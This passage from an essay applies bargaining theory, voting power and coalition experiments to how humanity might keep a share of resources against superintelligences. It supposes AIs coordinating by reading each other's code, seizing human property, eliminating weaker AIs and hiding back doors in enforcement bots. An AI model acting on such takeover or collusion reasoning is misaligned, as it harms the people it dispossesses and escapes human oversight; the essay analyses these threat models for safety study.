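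When the parties take turns making claims, each does better the more clearly the other sees its claims, and worse the more clearly it sees the other's. Wolitzky illustrates this with a simplified version in which some offers get lost. In the earlier example of alternating offers, where a unit lost a tenth of its value each round, whoever made the offer could ask for 52.6 of the 100 units. If a fifth of S's offers get lost and all of H's arrive, H can ask for 62.1 when it makes the offer, and S can ask for only 44.1 when it does.

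H gains from being clear, but only in dividing whatever the two are bargaining over. If S holds 98 units throughout the talks and only 2 are in dispute, being clear raises H's opening demand from 1.05 units to 1.24. The gain also depends on S being harder to read than H, and S would benefit from becoming clearer too. H's skill at reading S, which was valuable with the boxed AI, works against H here. Wolitzky suggests that a firm may benefit from skilled lawyers, who write clear offers, and a busy chief executive, who pays little attention to the replies.

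Predictability has a different use if S keeps making new claims. Wolitzky finds that patient parties can sustain almost any division of the surplus if the claimant and responder see the same evidence, because the claimant then knows when it has crossed a line. If only the responder sees the evidence, the claimant takes the whole surplus under a wide range of strategies. H should therefore publish what it observes and how it will respond. Firms and governments that hide cyberattacks against them do the opposite.

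In every equilibrium of Wolitzky's model, if a single rejection starts a conflict that can never end, the probability that conflict has broken out approaches certainty as the game goes on. Eventually a claim looks worse than it is, and the responder can't always let such claims pass, because the claimant would then have no reason to hold back. H would do better with reversible responses, if it has any that S would notice.

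### Equally reliable rivals

How much H can earn by being trustworthy depends on what alternatives A and B have. If they could build their own inspector for 0.2 units, H could get no more than 0.2 for the job, even though the agreement is worth 10 to them. If another AI were just as trustworthy and would do the job for 0.1, H would have to accept 0.1 too. H can get more than the next-best choice would only by being better at the job. For example, if A and B expected to lose half a unit through the mistakes or disloyalty of any other go-between, H's reliability would be worth an extra half-unit to them.

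Among the twenty superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example, H would probably have no such lead. They cooperate because they can read one another's code, so they can already believe one another, and any two that wanted a go-between could choose from eighteen others. H's best chance would come earlier, when AIs have begun to make deals but can't yet prove much to one another. An AI whose makers had spent years testing it in public might then be the only one that both sides trusted. H would have to use that trust to secure a lasting share before the others learned to do without H.

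## Votes, vetoes and who enforces them

While the other superintelligences still need H's word, H could ask for a formal right in return, such as a vote, a veto or title to property. Aruna's brother had only his signature, and it gave him leverage over the sale of the house. The value of such a right depends on the rules for using it and on whether anyone enforces them.

Suppose that humanity (H) and two superintelligences can share 100 units only by passing a motion, that they all get nothing if no motion passes, and that nobody can break the rules. If a motion needs all three votes, H can block any division it dislikes, and an even split gives it 33.3 units. If a motion needs only two votes, the superintelligences can take 50 each and leave H out, though H might still offer one of them its vote in return for a smaller share than the other would ask, as the next section discusses. If each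 superintelligence has two votes, H has one, and a motion needs four, H's vote is worthless because a motion passes exactly when both superintelligences support it.

### Luxembourg's single vote

Luxembourg once had a vote that could not change the outcome of certain decisions in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. The EEC's Council of Ministers made most of its decisions by weighted voting. From 1958, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. When the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the EEC's executive, a motion needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could decide the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. In these decisions, Luxembourg was a *null player*, a participant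 that adds nothing to any group it joins.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that the treaty's other rules, which textbooks often leave out, did give Luxembourg some power. On matters that didn't require a Commission proposal, a motion needed 12 votes and the support of at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could complete their majority. It couldn't change the result for any other group. If the six countries declared their support in random order, Luxembourg would complete a majority in one order out of 60. It counted as much as Germany when the treaty called for a simple majority of countries, and it could block anything that needed unanimity.

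A larger share of the votes would not necessarily have helped. In 1973 the EEC admitted Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom and revised the voting weights. *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, from CVCE, a research centre on European history, lists the new weights. Luxembourg's share fell from 1 vote in 17 to 2 in 58, but its votes could now decide the outcome even on Commission proposals, because a motion needed 41 votes and the four largest countries had 40 between them.

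Luxembourg also had close partners in Belgium, with which it had formed an economic union in 1922, and the Netherlands. By 1960 the three countries had built the Benelux Union, with its own parliament and a committee of foreign ministers. Suppose they had agreed to cast all five of their votes together, following whatever any two of them wanted. If France, Germany and Belgium favoured a motion and the Netherlands opposed it, Luxembourg would then decide how the five votes were cast, and so whether the motion passed. If the countries voted in random order, Luxembourg's chance of being the decisive country would rise from zero to 10 per cent. The chances of Belgium and the Netherlands would fall from 15 per cent each to 10, and those of the three large countries would not change.

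Luxembourg's gain in this calculation therefore comes entirely from its partners. H could likewise gain influence by joining a bloc of friendly AIs, but only if those AIs wanted it there enough to give up some of their own influence.

### The right to make proposals

These calculations show who can decide a yes-or-no vote, but they leave out who writes the motion. David Baron and John Ferejohn studied this in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). In their model, the members of a legislature divide a fixed sum by majority vote. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the members try again in the next round, when every unit is worth a little less to them.

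Suppose three members divide 100 units by majority vote. Each is equally likely to propose the split, and the units lose a tenth of their value each round. A member who votes no would get 33.3 units on average in the next round, which are worth 30 now, so the proposer offers 30 to one of the others and nothing to the third, and keeps 70. With 21 members, such as H and Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, the proposer needs ten other votes, offers about 4.3 units for each, and keeps 57.

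In this model, a member with no resources does as well as anyone else if it has the same vote and the same chance to propose. In the three-member case, H averages 33.3 units. But the chance to propose matters more than the vote. Suppose H can vote but never propose, and let v be its average share if a new round starts. No proposer will offer more than 0.9v for H's vote, so H's average share can't exceed 0.9v, which means v must be zero. H's average share is also zero if every motion needs its consent, because H will accept next to nothing if it expects only a similar offer in the next round.

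Now suppose H can propose but not vote. Three superintelligences vote, two votes pass a motion, and all four parties are equally likely to propose. When its turn comes, H offers two of the voters just enough to get their support and keeps the rest. H averages 11.8 units, and each superintelligence averages 29.4.

These results assume that members don't reward or punish one another for earlier rounds. Without that assumption, if there are at least five members and they are patient enough, the model has equilibria that support any division. Still, the simple version gives H a reason to ask for a guaranteed turn at putting motions to a vote, as well as a veto.

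### What people offer when the other side can refuse

In the model, a veto without the right to propose is worthless because H takes whatever it can get, but people don't always do that. Experimenters measure what a bare veto is worth among people by comparing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other can refuse, with the *dictator game*, which is identical except that the receiver can't refuse.

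*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of the offers. *Dictator Games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred dictator game experiments. Dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average, and more than a third gave nothing.

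The veto seems to be worth about 12 per cent of the money, though this is a rough comparison between different sets of experiments. The other 28 per cent comes from generosity, or perhaps from a wish to look generous. S would have no such motive, so all of H's share would have to come from the veto. That share would also depend on S expecting H to refuse a bad offer, and the discussion of unfair offers showed that refusing is hard for a representative whose people might die as a result.

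### Would a superintelligence honour a veto?

In an ultimatum game, the experimenter makes sure that nobody is paid if an offer is rejected. A veto among governments can be much less secure. In 1965, France began to boycott the EEC Council's meetings. The crisis ended with the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966, under which ministers would "endeavour, within a reasonable time, to reach solutions" that all of them could adopt when very important national interests were at stake. According to CVCE, unanimity then became the Council's normal procedure until 1985.

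So Luxembourg could veto almost anything, even though its vote under the treaty was worthless on many matters. But the veto worked only as long as the other governments respected it. On 18 May 1982, the ministers approved higher farm prices by majority vote, although the United Kingdom had said that its vital interests were at stake. The British government had been blocking the increase to win concessions on its payments to the EEC budget, and the others decided that they had waited long enough. *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (Deniau, 1984) identifies the 1982 vote as important.

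The same test applies to H. Suppose the rules forbid dividing the 100 units without H's consent. S can still take them, so H's veto is worth only what S would lose by breaking the rule. If the other superintelligences responded by refusing to trade with S, and S lost 30 units as a result, S would get 70 by ignoring H. Under bargaining theory, H would then get 15 if the 70 is S's disagreement payoff, or 30 if it is S's outside option. If nobody reacted and S lost only the 2 units that a seizure destroys, H would be back to 1 or 2. H's leverage therefore depends on the others' reasons for reacting.

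### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that they might do so for their own protection. He compared a future with far more capable robots to a country one might retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect other people's property. Hanson thought that if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" even if the robots didn't share their values.

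The argument treats law as a promise by everyone in a large group to side with whoever is under attack. A strong party that robs a weak one then faces a still stronger alliance. Members don't need to be kind to keep the promise, because breaking it is risky. Conspirators need a majority to do it safely, and anyone they approach has a reason to report them. A successful raid would also show everyone that raids can succeed, so each raider would have to worry about being the next victim.

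A calculation shows how strong the last reason might be. Suppose humans own 1 of the 100 units and twenty equally rich superintelligences own the rest. If the superintelligences take the humans' unit and share it, each goes from 4.95 units to 5. This is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 per cent risk that each of them will later lose everything. In general, the risk that just cancels the gain equals the humans' share of the total. If humans owned half of everything, robbing them would be worthwhile even at a risk of just under 50 per cent. Under this kind of law, humans would therefore be safer owning very little.

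Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Alaska has about $1 trillion of property, excluding what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could take it by amending the Constitution, and could beat Alaska in a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel safe investing afterwards. He would give AIs the right to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. Salib and Goldstein also propose such rights, but they expect AIs to want human labour. Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people only collect income from what they own.

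Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took farm produce from peasants and eliminated private trade between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Civil war and the aftermath of the First World War must explain some of that. A bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas taking it from people who produce nothing wouldn't discourage them from working.

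### An exception for humans

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, argues that AIs could adopt a rule that protects only those who do useful work. Assadi replies that every AI may become obsolete one day. A weak AI that helped rob useless humans would help set a precedent for robbing useless AIs, including itself once better ones replaced it. Even the strongest AIs, which have no such fear, might avoid setting that precedent because the weaker ones could go on strike or demand higher wages for the risk.

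This is a reasonable answer for a world with many kinds of AI that keep overtaking one another, but AIs might get around it in several ways. Filan suggests that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that an efficient economy would probably always need some small, cheap models. AIs might also be able to upgrade themselves instead of becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan replies that designers can make AIs easy to upgrade, but evolution didn't make brains that way.

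Filan also asks why people eat pigs, since by Assadi's reasoning they should spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day treat people the same way. Assadi replies that pigs don't take part in a mutual rule against killing. He adds that until recently hardly anyone had thought about being overtaken by AIs, while AIs will know from the start that better ones are coming. Both differences are real, but the example remains awkward for him because plenty of people who worry about AI still eat pork.

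The more general reply to Hanson is that capable agents can agree on an exception and stop there. Suppose the AIs decide that only AIs have property rights. The line between AIs and humans is unusually clear, so an AI could expect that robbing humans would not lead to robbing AIs. If the AIs could prove this to one another, the added risk might be 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. By the earlier calculation, they would then gain by robbing humans who owned more than 0.01 of the 100 units.

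Assadi asks why the coalitions would divide humans from AIs instead of having some of each on both sides. If AIs have rights from the beginning, he expects many organisations to include both, leaving no obvious camp of "AIs" to join. Other supporters of Hanson's idea similarly want one legal system for everyone, with as many kinds of robot and human–robot combinations as possible, to blur the line between humans and AIs. This seems a sensible precaution, though superintelligences that wanted an exception could presumably define a human precisely.

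He also doubts that AIs will be able to prove their intentions. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he says, and if several AIs jointly built a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, one of them might hide a back door in it. But he accepts that AIs that coordinated perfectly would have no reason to keep property rights. The twenty superintelligences in Yudkowsky's example come close to perfect coordination, since they cooperate by reading each other's code. Hanson's law would protect humans better in an earlier period, when AIs still had to judge one another by past behaviour.

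AIs could also impoverish humans without breaking any law. If most voters were AIs, they could tax land so heavily that people living on savings could not afford to stay on it. A superintelligence could persuade people to sign away their property in valid contracts. H would see through such a contract and could advise against it, but it couldn't outvote the AIs on a tax.

### The argument over owning galaxies

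By early 2026, people were publicly arguing about whether property would survive, because some well-known writers on AI expected shares in AI companies to buy their owners whole galaxies one day. Part of the disagreement is about whether the AIs would be obedient. If an AI follows a specification that requires it to respect the law, existing fortunes might well last, at least while those who can change the specification leave it alone. That doesn't help with S, which doesn't care about humans.

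Sceptics argue that property titles are just entries in government databases and mean nothing without force behind them. The Spanish, for example, did not respect the Aztecs' ownership of their gold. Sceptics accept that several AIs might well recognise each other's property, but say humans would no more be party to that agreement than dogs that mark trees are party to human contracts. One answer is that ownership doesn't depend on human ideas. Wolf packs keep to separate territories, and "whoever got here first keeps it" is an easy way for any two rivals to avoid a fight. That may be a good reason to expect AIs to have property among themselves, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to respect ours, since wolves settle their borders only with other wolves.

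Assadi's strongest historical evidence is that conquerors have often taken less than they could. The British didn't confiscate all property in India, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Large differences in organisation don't always lead to theft either. Amazon, for example, has no reason to rob a man selling ice cream on a beach. The worst cases usually involve societies with no common legal system. His worst example is Tasmania, where colonists killed much of the native population and exiled the rest. He concludes that people are in most danger if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, and in least danger if AIs join the economy gradually and come to depend on its laws. Assadi, whose employer sells training environments to AI companies, puts the chance of a sudden "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves, at 5 to 10 per cent.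 Others in the field would put it much higher.

Whether a seat gives humanity leverage also depends on how many strong parties there are. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that a small player among many has an interest in upholding the rules that let it use the others' abilities. A conspiracy would be hard to organise among millions of AIs of similar strength, but easy among three that were together stronger than everyone else. S is the extreme case because it can seize 98 units whatever anyone else does.

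### Promises and shifting power

Fearon's problem applies to any law or share that S agrees to today, because a side that grows stronger may reopen the terms. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this problem can leave both sides worse off by giving the weakening side a reason to fight early.

Suppose 10 of the 100 units are available this year and 90 later. This year, H can still shut S down and has an even chance of winning a conflict. Later, S would have a 99% chance of winning. A conflict at either time destroys 10 units, and the winner takes the rest. If they fight now, each can expect 45 units, so both would prefer an agreement to take 50 each.

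But S can't make that agreement credible. When the time comes, S could expect 79.2 of the 90 remaining units by fighting, so it won't accept less, and H can get at most 10.8. Even if S hands over all 10 of this year's units, H ends up with no more than 20.8. An H that valued every unit equally would therefore attack now, even though S would have liked a deal and both parties know that a fight wastes 10 units.

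The problem is smaller if power shifts less. If S's later chance of winning were only 60 per cent, it could expect 48 of the remaining units by fighting, which would leave up to 42 for H. With the 10 units available this year, H could get as much as 52. That is more than the 45 it expects from fighting now, so a peaceful deal would be possible. A slow rise in S's power therefore gives S time to compensate H along the way.

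A representative that mainly wants humans to survive might not attack at all, because it could well prefer 20.8 units for certain to an even chance of extinction. If S knew this, it would offer still less. H would do better to take what it can in forms that don't depend on S's further cooperation, such as resources that people can already use or defences that still work when S is stronger. S might also be able to alter its own code to force itself to keep its promise. H could verify the change, but S would also have to be unable to undo it or to build a successor without it. Other superintelligences that had promised nothing could still take H's share unless S had also agreed to defend it.

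The Cherokees made treaties with the United States and took up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged. Under Andrew Jackson, the government took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other tribes then trusted American offers much less and the wars against them grew worse. He may be right, but that harm came later and did not get the Cherokees their land back.

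## When a small party decides between rival coalitions

Most of the examples so far treat the superintelligences as one party, S, which can take 98 of the 100 units whatever H does. But they might be rivals, and rivals sometimes offer a weak party a share for taking their side. Suppose there are two, A and B. How much H can gain from their rivalry depends on what A and B could get without H, separately and together.

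### What H adds to each group

Game theorists describe such a situation by listing what each possible group could get without outside help. Suppose A and B could each get 40 units alone and 99 together. H gets nothing alone but adds 1 unit to any group it joins, so A and H could get 41 and all three could get 100.

The *Shapley value* turns such a list into shares. If the parties join one at a time and each receives whatever its arrival adds, a party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of joining.

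| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| A, H, B | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| B, A, H | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| B, H, A | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| H, A, B | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| H, B, A | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Average | 49.67 | 49.67 | 0.67 |

H adds 1 unit unless it comes first, when there is nobody to help. The Shapley value can also arise from bargaining. *Bargaining and value* (1996) describes a negotiating procedure that produces it when the parties can pay each other. The same procedure produces Nash's solution when nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees.

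The *core* is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. A and B can get 99 by themselves, so they would leave any deal that gave them less in total. H can therefore get at most 1. The core contains every division in which H gets between 0 and 1 and neither A nor B gets more than 59.

If A and B refused to work together and bid for H's help instead, the winner would get 41 units rather than 40, so neither would bid more than 1. H might therefore get the full unit that its help adds, but no more.

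If H added nothing to any group it joined, it would be a null player, as Luxembourg was on Commission proposals. Its Shapley value would be 0. Its share in the core would also be 0, because A and B could take all 100 units without it.

### When any two can take everything

Now suppose that nobody can get anything alone, but any two of the three can take all 100 units. This is the majority vote from the previous section, with three voters and two votes needed. H is *pivotal* whenever it arrives second, because it turns a losing group into a winning one. That happens in a third of the orders, so H's Shapley value is 33.3. This is 50 times higher than before, although H has no more independent power.

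The core, meaning the set of divisions that no pair would want to leave, is empty. A division in the core would have to give every pair at least 100 units. Adding up the three pairs counts each party twice, so the parties would need at least 150 units between them, and they have only 100. Somebody can therefore always break up an agreement with a better offer, including an agreement that favors H. If A and B settle on 50 each, H can offer A 60 and keep 40. B would then be left out, so it might offer H 50, and A would have to make a new offer to one of them.

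The bargaining ends when two parties make a binding agreement. If every pair is equally likely to form and splits the units evenly, H has a two-thirds chance of getting 50 units and a one-third chance of getting nothing. That averages 33.3, but a representative that mainly wants humans to survive would care a great deal about the chance of getting nothing. If H's utility is the square root of its units, it would prefer any certain share above 22.2 to this gamble.

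People in this position tend to leave somebody out. In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), groups of three bargained over payments due at regular intervals. The payments went out only while a majority agreed on how to divide them, and there were few other rules. The most common agreement was an even split between two players.

H could try to avoid this by asking for less. If it wants only 10 units for its support, A gets 90 by joining H but only 50 by joining B. B, which would otherwise get nothing, might then offer H 20, and A might offer 30. The bidding could continue until H was getting nearly 50, at which point A and B would do just as well by joining each other.

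But A and B can both foresee that the bidding will leave one of them with about 50 and the other with nothing, so each does better by agreeing to an even split at the start. A might also use H's offer to get more from B. If B knows that A can get 90 by joining H, it may offer A 91 and keep 9, since it would otherwise get nothing. H's offer would then have increased A's share and left H with nothing.

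H would be in a much stronger position if A and B couldn't deal with each other. Suppose H and either of them can together take all 100 units, but A and B get nothing as a pair because neither trusts the other. H's Shapley value rises to 66.7. The only division in the core gives H all 100 units, because A and B would bid against each other until neither had anything left to offer.

| Situation | H's Shapley value | H's share in the core |
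|---|---|---|
| H adds nothing to any group | 0 | 0 |
| H adds 1 unit to any group | 0.67 | 0 to 1 |
| Any two parties can take all 100 units | 33.3 | The core is empty |
| H and either rival can take all 100, but A and B can't deal | 66.7 | 100 |

### How close the contest has to be

A small party can be pivotal only if a small margin decides everything. Elections work like this, but most conflicts probably don't. Suppose that A and B would fight over the 100 units, and that each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A and B each have a strength of 49.5, and H has a strength of 1. A can expect 50.5 units if H joins it and 49.5 if H joins B, so A would give H at most 1 unit to join its side instead of B's. This is much closer to the case in which H adds 1 to any group than to the case in which any two parties can take everything.

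Votes could give H more if something made the others respect them. Suppose that H and Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences have one vote each and that a motion needs eleven. If everyone votes independently, each has a Shapley value of 4.8. If the superintelligences form two disciplined blocs of ten, H and either bloc can pass a motion, and so can the two blocs together. As in the case where any two players can take everything, H's value is then 33.3, ten times what each superintelligence would get if its bloc divided its value evenly. If the blocs have eleven and nine members, H's value is zero because the larger bloc can pass any motion alone.

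Even when the blocs are equal, H has competitors, because a bloc that needs one more vote can get it from a member of the other bloc instead. A superintelligence that expects 3.3 units where it is might switch sides for 4, and H would then have trouble asking for much more than 4. H's 33.3 depends on two conditions: the members of each bloc can't or won't defect, and the two blocs can't agree with each other.

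### Misaligned with us and with each other

People who hope that humanity could tip the balance reasonably point out that superintelligences that don't share human goals probably don't share one another's either, so each has as much reason to fear the others as to fear humanity. Some optimists also expect AIs that are partly aligned with people to form a coalition around human interests, because those are what they have in common. They compare this to the Second World War, when the Allies could unite around democracy while the Axis powers had little to hold them together.

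Either side could gain H as a partner by giving it a small part of the resources, and H could warn A if B were planning a betrayal. Colonial history provides some precedents. When European powers fought each other for territory in North America, native peoples took sides, and their choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokees did much better than the Pequots or the Susquehannocks, at least until the United States no longer needed them.

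The usual reply is that strong parties talk to one another more easily than to weak ones. Imagine a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. Its envoy meets each side now and then, but the two powers meet constantly and understand each other's hints. Each soon works out what the tribe is offering the other. They use its offers to bargain in their own disputes, and eventually one buys off the other with something the tribe couldn't match.

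H solves part of this problem because it can follow and take part in all the talks. But the powers in the story also did not want to share the territory with a third party. If A and B can divide everything between themselves, including H means giving up a share and gaining nothing in return.

A and B might not have to trust each other. They could jointly build a successor, a new AI whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs, and hand over all their resources to it. Neither could then cheat the other, because neither would control any resources. Humans could not join the merger while nobody knew how to write human values into an AI. H could join, since by assumption it already has the right values and the others can verify this, but A and B would still have to decide how much weight to give its goals. If H adds 1 unit to the merger, they seem to have little reason to give it a weight of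 much more than 1 per cent.

This works only if A and B can make binding agreements. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of beating B in a war. To avoid the destruction of a war, they could roll a ten-sided die and let B win on one number. But if B won the roll, A could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of losing to 99 per cent. B might therefore prefer to fight at once. Rivals who can't bind themselves have a use for a third party, either to fight on their side or to help make a deal binding. H's opportunity would last until A and B learned to bind themselves, which superintelligences might do quickly.

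### After the ally wins

If H does tip the balance, it still has to secure a share of the winnings. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied a model in which parties with different amounts of power compete for a prize. A group with more than half the total power can eliminate everyone else, and its members share the prize in proportion to their power. The survivors can then eliminate one another by the same rule.

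Suppose H has 20 units of power, A has 35 and B has 45. Together, H and A have 55 and can eliminate B. But A would then have more than half of the remaining power, so it could eliminate H and keep the whole prize. H should therefore refuse to join A. For the same reason, neither H nor A should join B. All three stay together, and H gets 20 of the 100 units because it refused to join either side.

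H is safe here only because its rivals, A and B, have unequal power. If they had exactly 40 each, they could eliminate H and get 50 each, and neither could then eliminate the other. Even with unequal power, they could eliminate H if A could verify that B would keep a promise not to eliminate A afterward.

In an experiment at the University of Hawaii, 132 students played this game in groups of three, usually for $5. The player with 35 units of power opened by proposing an alliance with the weakest player 73 per cent of the time, and the weakest player accepted about half of the two-person alliances they were offered. When the weakest player proposed an alliance with the 35-unit player and the alliance formed, the stronger partner ended up with everything 79 per cent of the time. As the students learned, all three players stayed together more often, in about 40 per cent of the later games compared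 with 30 per cent of the early ones.

H would presumably not need the practice. But refusing a treacherous ally protects H only if A and B also distrust each other, and they may be better than students at telling whether a promise will be kept.

### Threats by groups

Nash's solution considers what each party would get if the talks failed, but not what two of the parties might do together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) adds this by treating whatever a group could get by leaving like a single party's outside option, which limits the agreement without changing the rest of Nash's formula.

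The threat to leave must also be believable. Two parties that leave together must divide what they get by the same rule everyone else uses, usually evenly, so a party can't break up an agreement by promising its partner a larger share than the rule allows.

In one example, three parties can get 100 units together and any two can get 80. The core is empty, because giving every pair at least 80 would take 120 units. But a pair that left would split its 80 units evenly, so a pair will leave only if both members are getting less than 40. Giving two parties 40 each is enough to keep any pair from leaving, and the third party gets 20. The even-split rule doesn't determine which party gets 20. If it is H, it still gets that much because the other two would lose 20 by leaving it out.

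If any two parties can take all 100 units, the same method gives two of them 50 each and the third nothing. If any two can take 98, the third gets 2. The third party gets exactly what the other two can't obtain without it, so the sceptic's premise about how little they would lose matters as much here as it did with a single S.

The rule can give H over ten times what it contributes. When A and B can get 40 units each or 99 together, and H adds 1, one rival gets 49.5 units, the other gets 40, and H gets the remaining 10.5. If A and B left, they would have to split their 99 units evenly. So if A already has 49.5, it gains nothing by leaving, and B has no way to persuade it.

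Two superintelligences probably wouldn't accept this restriction. B could offer A 50 units and keep 49, and both would be better off than with H. The core, which allows such offers, limits H to 1 unit. That seems the better prediction for parties that can write any contract.

What a party gets by leaving also depends on what the others do next. Vohra and Ray work through three cases:

- **A cartel.** Three identical firms could make a profit of 100 by acting as a monopoly. If one left and the other two stayed together, the leaver would make 44.4, which is more than a third of 100. But the remaining two would also make 44.4 between them, and they could make 25 each by splitting up. They would therefore split up, the leaver would make only 25, and nobody leaves.
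- **Pollution control.** Three identical countries get a payoff of 3.46 each if they all cooperate. A country that leaves gets 3.50, because the other two go on cutting pollution and it shares the benefit. They get 2.89 each. Every country would like to be the one that leaves, so full cooperation fails.
- **A research race.** Three identical firms compete for a single prize and do better research together. If research costs a pair about a tenth of what it costs a firm working alone, a pair can expect more than two-thirds of the prize. The three firms can still work together, but two of them can demand more than a third each, so the last one has to accept less. The greater the advantage of working together, the closer the pair gets to taking everything.

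H's situation is probably most like that of the odd firm in the research race. H could profit from staying out, like the country that leaves, only if A and B produced something people could enjoy without permission, such as a stable climate, and did not want to take the Earth for themselves. As in the cartel case, H would have some protection if the alliance between A and B would collapse without H. That might be true if A and B were rivals that needed H as a go-between, but an alliance that could survive without H would not have this reason to keep it.

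### How people treat a player who can't refuse

Experiments can show whether people share with someone whose consent they don't need. Güth and van Damme (1993), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, recruited 216 students at Tilburg University for an ultimatum game with a third player. One student proposed how to divide 120 points, worth 12 guilders, among the three of them. A second student could accept the proposal or reject it, in which case everyone got nothing. The third had no say. The proposer had to give each player at least 5 points.

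When the second student could see the whole proposal, proposers offered that student about 40 points, a third of the total, and the powerless student got about 10. When the second student could see only their own share, that student still got about 40, but the powerless student's share fell close to the minimum of 5 as the proposers gained experience. The proposers seem to have given the powerless student the extra 5 points or so in the first case because they feared a rejection.

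That fear was largely unfounded. Students who could see the whole proposal hardly ever rejected it, and experienced students never did so purely for the powerless player's sake. Rejections were common only when the second student could see just the powerless player's share. In the sessions where students went through all three conditions, they rejected 18 of 108 proposals when they could see only the powerless player's share, compared with 1 when they could see everything and 3 when they could see only their own share.

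In those blind cases, the powerless player did better than the player with the veto. Proposers gave a respectable share to the powerless player, whose share was visible, and almost nothing to the student with the veto. A powerless party can therefore benefit when the parties deciding on an offer can judge how they will be treated only by how the powerless party is treated. Superintelligences that can read one another's code would rarely have H's treatment as their only evidence.

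Okada and Riedl (1999), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, let proposers choose between including all three players and forming a pair with one of the others. Including everyone earned the group the most. Forming a pair reduced the total by between 6.7 and 30 per cent, depending on the version, and left the third player with nothing. A large majority of proposers chose a pair.

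Two players can gain by leaving out the third, even if this shrinks the total. If all three split 100 units evenly, each gets 33.3. A pair that loses 6.7 per cent of the total can split 93.3 units and get 46.7 each, and a pair that loses 30 per cent can still get 35 each, so the excluded player bears the whole loss.

Between a sixth and almost a third of participants were excluded. A pair excludes one player in three, so a third was the maximum, and in the version with the most exclusion nearly every group left someone out. *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002) reports that the players who were included didn't punish proposers for excluding the third player.

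Riedl and Výrašteková found more concern for others when every player had some power. In their own game, a proposer divided 3,000 points with two responders, and either responder could reject the proposal and leave the proposer with nothing. About half the responders took account of what the other responder would get. Some of them rejected proposals that gave the other responder too little, but some were less kind and rejected proposals that gave the other too much. The remaining responders considered only their own share.

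Players may also do worse if the others regard them as outsiders. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, experimenters made some players feel that they belonged to the same group, which left one player in the minority. When a majority player could divide money freely, they gave less to the minority player than to the other majority player. If AIs thought of themselves as a group, they might see H as a member because it is an AI, or as an outsider because it speaks for humanity.

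These results suggest that ordinary fairness doesn't reliably protect a party whose consent nobody needs. People often give something away in dictator games, but most proposers in Okada and Riedl's experiment left someone with nothing when they earned more by doing so. An AI that didn't care about humans would have even less reason to share with them.

Experiments on human subjects can't show how agents that read each other's code would behave. The subjects also play for small sums. In the last game of the Hawaii experiment, all three players stayed together 62 per cent of the time when the prize was $50 and 40 per cent of the time when it was smaller, although a comparison between sessions could not rule out chance. The experimenters also enforced every agreement, so a player with a majority could count on getting the money, whereas H would have no such assurance.

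The rules of the negotiation also matter. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures that in theory both lead to the Shapley value. People were more likely to reach an efficient agreement when they made one another offers than when they stated their own demands. But when everybody joined the agreement, the shares reflected each player's power more closely under the demand procedure. H might therefore prefer offers if its main worry is being left out.

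### Skilled agents and strong positions

AI agents have begun to negotiate for people, and one experiment shows how much a better negotiator is worth when the bargaining positions stay the same. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a budget of $100, and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with each other for a week without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

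The company ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People's possessions, budgets and wishes were the same in every run, so differences between runs reflect chance or the quality of the agents.

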